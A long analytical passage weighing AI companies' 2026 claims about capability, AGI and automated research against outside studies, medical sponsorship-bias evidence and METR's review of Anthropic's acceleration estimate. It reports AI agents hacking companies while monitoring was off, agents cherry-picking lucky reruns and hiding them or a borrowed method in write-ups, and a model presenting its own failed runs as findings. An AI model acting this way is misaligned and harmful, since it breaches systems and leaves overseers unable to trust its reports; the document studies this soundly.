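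*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it intentionally left its safeguards off during the test that led to the attack. OpenAI's report also showed that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Claude models were running without the usual safety monitoring when they hacked three companies during testing.

These admissions are probably true, since the companies had little reason to invent them. They are also in some ways better evidence of capability than a benchmark score, because a real company's defenses weren't designed as a test, nobody leaked the answers in advance, and the victim can confirm what happened. But one successful attack doesn't show how often the agents failed, and a list of 19 cases doesn't give a rate unless OpenAI also says how many tasks its agents carried out.

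The admissions also hurt companies less than they seem to. An agent that can break into a well-defended company is embarrassing for its developer, but it is obviously capable. OpenAI may also have had little choice about the most famous admission, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. That earns OpenAI less credit for honesty than revealing something nobody else would have found.

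A company that is open about its models' misbehavior may still report inaccurate scores, since a different team may produce the benchmark table, under different pressures and for different readers. OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks are more relevant to how accurately companies report scores, because they cast doubt on high scores its own models had earned.

The incidents expose one weakness in published safety tests. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that companies' tests before a release may "have not been representative" of how the models were actually used. If a company tests a model with its safeguards on and then runs it internally with some of them off, the published result can be accurate but not apply to the internal use. Chan suggested that this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents but didn't name one. Openness also carries a legal risk for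 companies, because a detailed report can help the people who sue them. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

### What happened in drug trials

Nobody has measured how much AI companies' interests affect their results overall, but researchers have studied the same question in medicine for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined the evidence in a review for Cochrane, an organization known for careful reviews of medical research. The review drew on 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

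Trials sponsored by a drug or device maker were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to report that the treatment worked (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60% of other trials reported that the treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 76% of sponsored trials did.

The evidence on side effects was much weaker. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* explains that an earlier version of the review had found sponsored trials less likely to report harms. In the 2017 version, the ratio for favorable safety results was 1.37, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored trials could have been either more or less likely to report such results.

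Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other trials on most standard quality checks, and sponsored trials did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The bias must have come from something else, perhaps a weak comparison drug or a decision not to publish a disappointing trial. The conclusions of sponsored trials were also less likely to match their results. This suggests that readers should be more suspicious of an AI company's conclusions than of its numbers.

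Even partly independent funding may reduce bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compared influential trials with some industry funding. The results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. But companies may pay the full cost of a trial when they are already confident that the drug works, so the funding may not have caused the whole difference. The same objection applies to the Cochrane figures.

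The ratios can't be applied to AI. They describe how often a trial has a favorable result, so a ratio of 1.27 doesn't mean a company's benchmark score is 27% too high. Medicine also has regulators who examine the data before a drug goes on sale, and thousands of independent trials to compare with the sponsored ones. AI has far fewer of these safeguards, which might make the bias larger. But anyone can rerun a public benchmark for much less than a clinical trial costs, which might make the bias smaller.

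Drug makers nearly always want a large trial to succeed, while AI companies sometimes prefer a result that shows low capability. The nearest medical parallel comes from earlier in the process, when a company is still deciding whether to pay for human trials. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal experiments and found smaller benefits in those sponsored by industry. A company at that stage loses money if it overestimates a drug that won't work. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions that favored the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 without industry sponsorship.

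## Whether test scores support claims of general intelligence and automated research

Cochrane's reviewers found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored drug trials than in other trials. AI companies' conclusions go furthest beyond their results when they announce that a model may be generally intelligent or that AI is starting to do AI research.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

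OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can learn and do whatever people can, but it has no agreed precise definition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* also quotes Brockman as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

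OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and supports this with tables of scores, which makes the claim easier to examine than a personal opinion. The most striking score is 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 7.8%.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, ran the test itself on games outside its public set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model and let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. Astra scored 99.9% in a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations, so the model also kept its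 hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

Both scores are legitimate, but only the lower one allows a fair comparison between developers. OpenAI's table lists 99.9% for Astra beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and its footnote describes changed settings only for Astra. If the Claude score comes from the standard harness, Astra's lead under equal conditions is about 33 points rather than 70.

The comparison with people is more impressive. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. The median is a demanding baseline because it excludes people who failed the level. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI, and it considers Astra's result a major milestone.

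ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and its games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of real life lacks. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra missed more than a third of the available points.

According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, outside researchers warn that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization. Prompt optimization doesn't seem to explain the ARC-AGI-3 result, since the two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember, and OpenAI says it didn't choose the settings for this benchmark.

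The other scores in OpenAI's table are a better reason for doubt. Astra got 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where Claude Fable 5.1 got 65.0%. On Artificial Analysis's combined index, Astra scored 61.2, behind three Claude models, including Fable 5.1 at 65.7. These figures don't settle whether Astra is AGI, since most people would fail Humanity's Last Exam. But they make the "most intelligent" claim debatable, and they show that a near-perfect score on a test of general learning doesn't guarantee strong results on other tests.

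### What the companies report about automated research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, discusses AI systems that could design their own successors. The company says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but of such systems it writes, "We are not there yet". According to Fortune (2026), Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

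Code is easy to count, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In the system card for Fable 5.1, published three months later, Anthropic said it hadn't seen AI cause a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. So the eightfold increase in code came with a much smaller increase in the pace of progress.

Anthropic has since tried to measure automated research directly. It estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The estimate weights each task by the time a person would need, which is better than counting lines of code. But it relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the figure would be too high if Claude overrates its contributions.

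OpenAI made a bolder claim on September 6, three days after launching Astra. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was making strong progress toward an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it doesn't say how often the system has to succeed. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

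By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor in its research organization. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown this produces 3.1 times as much science. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless fix adds a full workday to the total. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but they had much more computing power too.

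OpenAI made several of these points itself. It warned that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than its measures of activity, and said that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. That share is hard to interpret, since a one-page plan can determine a month of work and lead to thousands of lines of code.

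### What 46% means

OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report on November 18. It reported that for delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These are success rates on work that researchers chose to give to agents, and that choice can change. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Suppose a team delegates only these two kinds of work, and the share of monitoring rises from 10% to 40%. The overall success rate will rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents haven't improved.

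The bias could also run the other way, because researchers may trust agents with harder tasks as they improve, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement. OpenAI says its figures don't isolate changes in capability. Agents have clearly improved since March by other measures, so a change in the tasks probably doesn't explain the whole increase, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the increase comes from that change.

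The 46% also isn't the share of research that OpenAI has automated, because it excludes tasks nobody delegates and doesn't account for the time spent checking which attempts succeeded. Delegating a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success saves 1.38 hours on average before checking. The researcher gains almost an hour if checking takes half an hour, but loses time if it takes an hour and a half. So a model with this success rate can be very useful for code with good automatic tests but useless for an analysis that an expert has to check line by line.

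An example from mathematics suggests how much checking such work can need. OpenAI released a set of AI-generated results on October 6, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI.

OpenAI's staff seem to value the agents despite these problems. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. But people OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". Udinmwen (2026), writing for TechRadar, quotes the company's summary that "humans are still central to AI development".

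### Giving agents a whole research question

Outside researchers have given agents whole projects rather than tasks already narrowed down for them. The most detailed attempt is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They were partly responding to claims like OpenAI's in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. They note that OpenAI didn't mention this in the 81-page system card.

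In a method called shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's answer. The agent can't have memorized the answer or looked it up online, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike its usual input. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, a separate budget for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web.

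The authors gave the first paper a 2 and the second a 1 on a scale from 1 ("Strong Reject") to 6 ("Strong Accept"). They objected to the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and very dense writing.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Twelve of the study's coauthors had made predictions beforehand. Of the eleven who predicted whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, nine expected that they would. The coauthors were more realistic about the research, giving a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept.

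The agents' first ideas resembled those the human authors had started with. The agents went wrong after their early experiments gave disappointing results. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and then spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

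The agents had also asked AI reviewers for feedback and received many of the same criticisms that the human graders made later. They responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, not by redesigning the experiments.

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. This agent found better data, but it made several of the same mistakes and again produced no new method worth publishing. It managed its money in the opposite way from the OpenClaw agent, using up its $3,000 in just over two days.

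The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Conference grading is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would fail a second review. But grades of 1 and 2 aren't close to the acceptance threshold, and the graders' objections were specific.

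A more important limit is that no human attempted the same task. The original projects took months and used far more computing power, and many good researchers would fail to produce a NeurIPS paper in six days. The study shows that these agents couldn't do the projects in six days, but it doesn't show that a typical researcher would have done better. The limits on time and money are less of an excuse, though, because both OpenClaw agents had plenty left when they made their worst decisions.

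The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. It reports that Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Anthropic may have good safety reasons for the limits, but outsiders can't fully check what the company says its models contribute to research as a result.

### Inventing a method that people have already found

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test that uses a numerical measure instead of graders. An agent has to invent a training method that beats a strong existing one. The researchers then compare its improvement with that of a technique humans had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access, and the paper on that technique was too recent to be in the first two models' training data.

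GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and part of its score came from repeated runs. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye estimated the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns. This inflates a result just as testing ten equally good variants of a model and publishing the best score does.

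The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved much better. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the team found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments. This may be because agents in InnovationEval had to raise a number, which they could easily do by exploiting random variation, while agents writing a paper for expert readers had no such shortcut. If so, verifiable tasks make success easier to measure but also give agents more reason to fake it.

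By the time Epoch finished, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had come out. The human paper was probably in both models' training data. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding the published method, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 also tried the method but abandoned it after several bad results. Neither matched the original. These runs are weak evidence about whether the newer models can invent things, but they show that a model can struggle to make a good idea work even when it doesn't have to come up with the idea itself.

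InnovationEval has its own bias against the agents, because Epoch compared them with a single human idea that it already knew had worked. Researchers elsewhere presumably spent similar amounts of computing power that year on ideas that failed and didn't become the standard. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same 3,000 hours and the same starting point. Fable 5's result may also partly reflect Anthropic's limits on its research abilities.

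### Follow-up papers and everyday work

Both of those studies used very few problems. *Into the Unknown* (Kim et al., 2026) used more, though in the natural sciences instead of AI. Kim and colleagues worked with scientists from US national laboratories to choose fifteen recent papers, then gave agents each paper with its code and data and asked them to write a follow-up. Nine agents attempted all fifteen tasks, which took an average of about 14 hours each, and none of the 135 submissions passed.

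*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later analysis of the same submissions, reports that each had to clear three checks in turn to pass. The first covered integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper matched recorded results. The second covered completeness, and the third covered whether the work met the standard a scientist in the field would expect. GPT-6 Astra judged each submission four times against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Only 21 submissions passed the integrity check.

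That is worrying for anyone who plans to rely on such papers, but the scoring is very strict, because a submission has to meet every criterion. Suppose there are 60 criteria and an agent independently meets each one 90% of the time. It will meet all 60 only about 0.2% of the time (0.9⁶⁰), so 135 attempts will usually produce no passes. Zero passes therefore means that none of the papers was good enough to use without correction, though they may still have had some value. Whether a paper can be used without correction is still the right test for someone who wants to do without a human scientist.

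*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the Epoch Automation Reports, which tested AI on the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch gave partial credit, and the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements it would apply to an employee. If a person had submitted the work, Epoch would still have rejected it or asked for revisions on every task.

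Partial credit can mislead. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An experiment like that can satisfy most items on a checklist and still leave anyone who believes its conclusion worse informed than before.

The 65% average leaves out some of what AI can do, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models master them, the average could stay around 65% for years while AI takes over more of the job. A count of the tasks Epoch has handed over to AI would be more informative than the average.

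### Contradiction or different measurements

The company figures and the outside results look far apart, but they mostly describe different kinds of work.

| Source | Work given to agents | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Two-to-four-hour tasks that staff chose to delegate | Models in internal use | 46% completed without intervention |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The main question of an unpublished paper, over six days | Claude Opus 4.8 | Grades of 2/6 and 1/6 |
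| Owen and Bye | Inventing a training method | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | 15% of the human method's gain for Sol, no improvement for Fable 5 |
| *Into the Unknown* | Follow-ups to fifteen scientific papers | Nine agents | 0 of 135 passed |
| Hong and colleagues | Regular work at a research group | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | 65% of requirements met |

OpenAI's researchers decide what to study, break it into pieces, and step in when an agent goes wrong. The outside tests remove most of that help. An agent with an independent 46% chance of completing each task in a ten-task project would finish the whole project about once in 2,400 tries. Real agents can retry a failed step, so their odds are better. But an agent that is very useful to a human researcher can still fail at nearly every project it attempts alone.

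The failures in the shadow evaluations don't refute OpenAI's claim about its research intern, because the questions took days but weren't well-defined tasks under human direction, as OpenAI's definition requires. The failures do show how much the claim depends on tasks being well-defined. A reader who takes "research intern" to mean someone who can answer a question independently will expect far more than OpenAI has claimed.

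The word "open-ended" causes similar confusion. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Anthropic's essay cites Claude's rising success in "open-ended" coding sessions, which a language model judged, as evidence of progress toward self-improvement. A coding session can lack a fixed answer without requiring Claude to choose a research question or decide to abandon a week of work.

Brockman's claim about AGI is harder to reconcile with the outside evidence, because Epoch tested the same model. If AGI means the ability to learn any skill a person can, Astra doesn't qualify, because it can't yet do a research group's regular work to an acceptable standard. It does meet some weaker definitions, such as matching people on many unfamiliar problems. Because Brockman left the definition to users, no test could prove his claim wrong.

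OpenAI's agents succeeded only 25% of the time on code for running finished models, even though people can check whether such code works and measure its speed. The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks therefore doesn't explain all of the agents' difficulties. Large, unfamiliar codebases may be hard for other reasons.

An open problem can also be a verifiable task. The Riemann hypothesis was one of the most famous open problems until Alpöge and Claude proved it in November, and a computer can check the proof. Alpöge chose the direction, but Claude's share of the work probably still took more ingenuity than most AI papers do. The agents' weakness therefore seems to lie more in judging their own progress when nothing outside them gives a clear answer than in a simple lack of intelligence or originality.

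### How far newer models have moved

The least favorable results come from models that are no longer the best available. Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 for their main experiments, and Epoch's clean test of invention used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. By December 2026, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The newer models' gains vary widely between tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific computing, up from 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Astra's launch table. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on the same test, compared with 21.4% for Fable 5. On AutomationBench, OpenAI's score rose from 18.1% to 41.4%. But Astra gained only 1.4 points on DeepSWE, a coding test, and 0.4 points on LifeSciBench, a biology test. A large improvement on some kinds of work is therefore a poor guide to how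 much better the newer models would do on a shadow evaluation.

OpenAI's interviews with its staff offer a little evidence about AI's ability to generate research ideas. Staff credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" in keeping an edge over AI in generating ideas. These are insiders' accounts of a few examples, and "helped generate" could describe anything from a useful suggestion to the main idea. But they concern an ability that models lacked in the outside tests, and they involve a newer model than any used in those tests.

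Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their work with more papers and stronger models. They need new unpublished papers each time, because a model that has seen the answer can't be tested fairly. Testers have little time, since the method Epoch chose went from unknown to probably memorized before Epoch finished its write-up.

### Whether verifiable progress is enough

AI could speed up AI research a great deal without ever writing a good paper on its own. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes how some observers see AI's growing role inside the leading companies as a sign that full automation is coming. A more modest argument is that many problems in AI research already have a number to improve, such as training time or the cost of running a model, and agents could keep trying ideas until that number gets better.

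The company Prime Intellect had agents based on 18 frontier models compete to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents worked unaided in 153 runs, which lasted up to eight days. Kirgis and colleagues list Prime Intellect's work on this problem among several cases where agents beat expert humans.

Agents can make fast progress without good judgment on problems where a computer can check the answers, as long as they have enough computing power. Suppose each of an agent's ideas has a 2% chance of working. If a computer can test them, 100 independent ideas give an 87% chance of at least one success, and nobody has to look at the failures. If an expert needs a day to judge each idea, the same search takes 100 days of expert time.

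This argument has two weaknesses. First, an idea can win by luck, which InnovationEval's agents exploited. Researchers can correct for this fairly cheaply by testing the winning idea again. Second, Prime Intellect isn't convinced that methods from such a contest would work at the scale of frontier model training. Finding out requires much larger experiments, and a company can't afford to run thousands of them.

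The usual reply, based on Amdahl's law, is that the parts of research AI can't speed up will limit how much research speeds up overall. OpenAI accepts the general point. In its September report, it expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' effort and says computing power may become a tighter limit.

Some of the limits may not be visible yet. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of the practice environments in which companies now train models. Few people realized how important good ones were until they turned out to be useful. The newsletter also mentions the need to collect data from physical experiments, which AI can't speed up much.

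But a bottleneck can limit a speedup and still leave room for a large one. Even if research could never go more than five times faster, ten years of progress could happen in two. Agents could also loosen some limits, for example by using scarce computing power more efficiently. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is compatible with both arguments, because the estimate is based on well-specified tasks and a doubling is far below most proposed limits.

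Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on the skills they tested. Their agents' failures may hardly matter to the pace of progress if most of the gains come from measurable improvements, but they matter much more if the gains depend on a few good decisions about what to try next. Companies could help settle this by publishing where the ideas behind each new model came from and how much each idea contributed, though rivals would learn a lot from that information.

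The gap could also close quickly if AI became good at judging research. Companies could then train agents on open-ended questions much as they now train them on mathematics and code, with an AI reviewer in place of the proof checker. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, but this is weak evidence of good judgment because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. One of the outside AI tools had recommended accepting early drafts. A better test would be whether AI reviewers could tell strong papers from weak ones in a mixed set of unpublished work.

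## How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, a claim only insiders can check

AI R&D acceleration is how many times faster a company develops new models when its staff use AI. A factor of 2 would mean that AI lets the company make in one year the progress that would otherwise take two. Outsiders can give an agent a research question and grade its answer, but they can't measure acceleration because estimating it requires internal records, such as the scores of unreleased models and the computing power used to train them. Anthropic made several public statements in 2026 about its own acceleration, and METR reviewed them with increasing access to the evidence.

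### February: a conclusion without enough evidence

In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research, relying heavily on evidence the public couldn't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions internal tests of research skills, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic, but didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

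METR accepted the conclusion but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate. Among other things, it criticized the survey for its small sample and for counting a missing answer as a "no". The sample size probably mattered more. If a company surveys 16 people and all 15 who answer say no, up to 18% of all staff might still say yes, at the usual 95% confidence level. Counting the missing answer as a "no" only lowers that limit to 17%. The mistake is still worrying in a document about catastrophic risk, because the person who didn't answer may have been the one who disagreed.

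METR recommended a bigger sample, finer answer options and a different framing of the questions. It also wanted Anthropic to report evidence that would give earlier warning of acceleration. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it wrote a second review covering the expected changes. But it told readers to refer to the first, which judged the report as Anthropic originally sent it.

### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

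In its next risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer show much improvement.

Anthropic therefore relied more on indirect evidence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its production software. In the same report, Anthropic acknowledged that the speedup from AI was significant but said it was less than twofold.

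Anthropic was less sure in the private version. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from it to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Few people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would have guessed that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and uncertain. Suppose the estimate was 1.9 with a standard error of 0.3. The chance that the true factor exceeded 2 would then be about 37%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the real chance may have been lower.

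The August report was generally open. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for volunteering a lot of new and sometimes alarming information.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR began its own investigation on August 12, two days before the public report came out, and finished on October 29. The investigation had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, that is about half a year of work for one person. The team held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff.

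Anthropic also gave METR data that outsiders rarely see. METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes measurements from pretraining (when a model learns from large amounts of text) and reinforcement learning (when it practices tasks and gets rewards for success). It also includes the company's computing budgets for different kinds of training, benchmark scores of internal models, its own analyses of the speedup, and forecasts for a future model.

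The dates when most Anthropic employees got access to new models were especially useful because they let METR put internal and public models on the same timeline. An unreleased model may help with research for months before the public hears of it, if it ever does.

METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models, so the models' scores are Anthropic's own measurements. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests from METR. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion.

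### Putting every model on one scale

To measure whether progress has sped up, METR needed a scale that works for both old and new models. A single benchmark rarely does, because if it is easy enough to distinguish the models of early 2024, the models of late 2026 will get almost everything right.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, developed by Epoch AI, gets around this by combining many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare students who took different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The formula is:

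expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. This works even if most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap in which benchmarks they were tested on.

Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 27% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The formula puts A's capability two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and B's one unit below the hard one's. These scores alone don't show which model is better. But if a third model scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one, its capability is three units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and equal to the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore three units harder than the easy one,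 so A and B are equally capable.

Anthropic's version, which METR calls AECI, includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so an outsider would need the internal test results to recalculate AECI. Anthropic combined its data with Epoch's public data, but the two overlap so little that AECI scores aren't directly comparable with the public index.

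Analysts look for acceleration by plotting the scores against time and fitting two straight lines that meet at a chosen date. They divide the slope of the second line by the slope of the first. If a company's models gained 15 points a year before the date and 30 afterward, the ratio is 2.

METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, Anthropic's progress in the last year would have taken almost two years. An earlier Anthropic system card had given a ratio of about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9.

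### How solid the estimate is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

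The shape of the curve matters because newer models are near the top of many benchmarks. The harder a benchmark's hardest tasks are compared with the rest, the more a model's capability has to improve to go from 90% to 95%, and the scores don't directly show how much harder those tasks are.

Saturated tests make this worse. In the formula, going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to about 67%. A few errors in the answer key could therefore hide a real improvement or make one appear where there is none, unless the model has also been tested on harder benchmarks. METR listed the growing saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks among its concerns.

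When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores could distort the combined trend and 1.4 could be too low. A third possibility is that Anthropic has sped up more than other companies.

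The choice of benchmarks can matter as much as the choice of models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for an earlier acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and found one on three of four measures. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies haven't focused their recent training on work under those limits. An index with many tests of that kind might show less acceleration.

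Anthropic's progress may also have jumped once instead of becoming permanently faster. Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year and then gained 30 in one year. Their pace may have doubled, or they may have made a one-time jump of 15 points on top of the usual 15. They will gain another 30 points the next year if the pace has doubled, but only 15 if it was a jump.

The release of Claude Mythos, a larger kind of model than Anthropic had sold before, is an obvious candidate for such a jump. METR thought the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, had Claude redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. The data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times as fast as before, or 1.69 times if the faster pace began ten weeks later.

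These refits used a published graph without the underlying data, and dprkay warned that the apparent pattern might be noise. But they show that a jump and a lasting acceleration can both be real. Dprkay guessed that Anthropic's progress had been about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice the old pace. A ratio averaged over the whole year can't distinguish that from a steady doubling.

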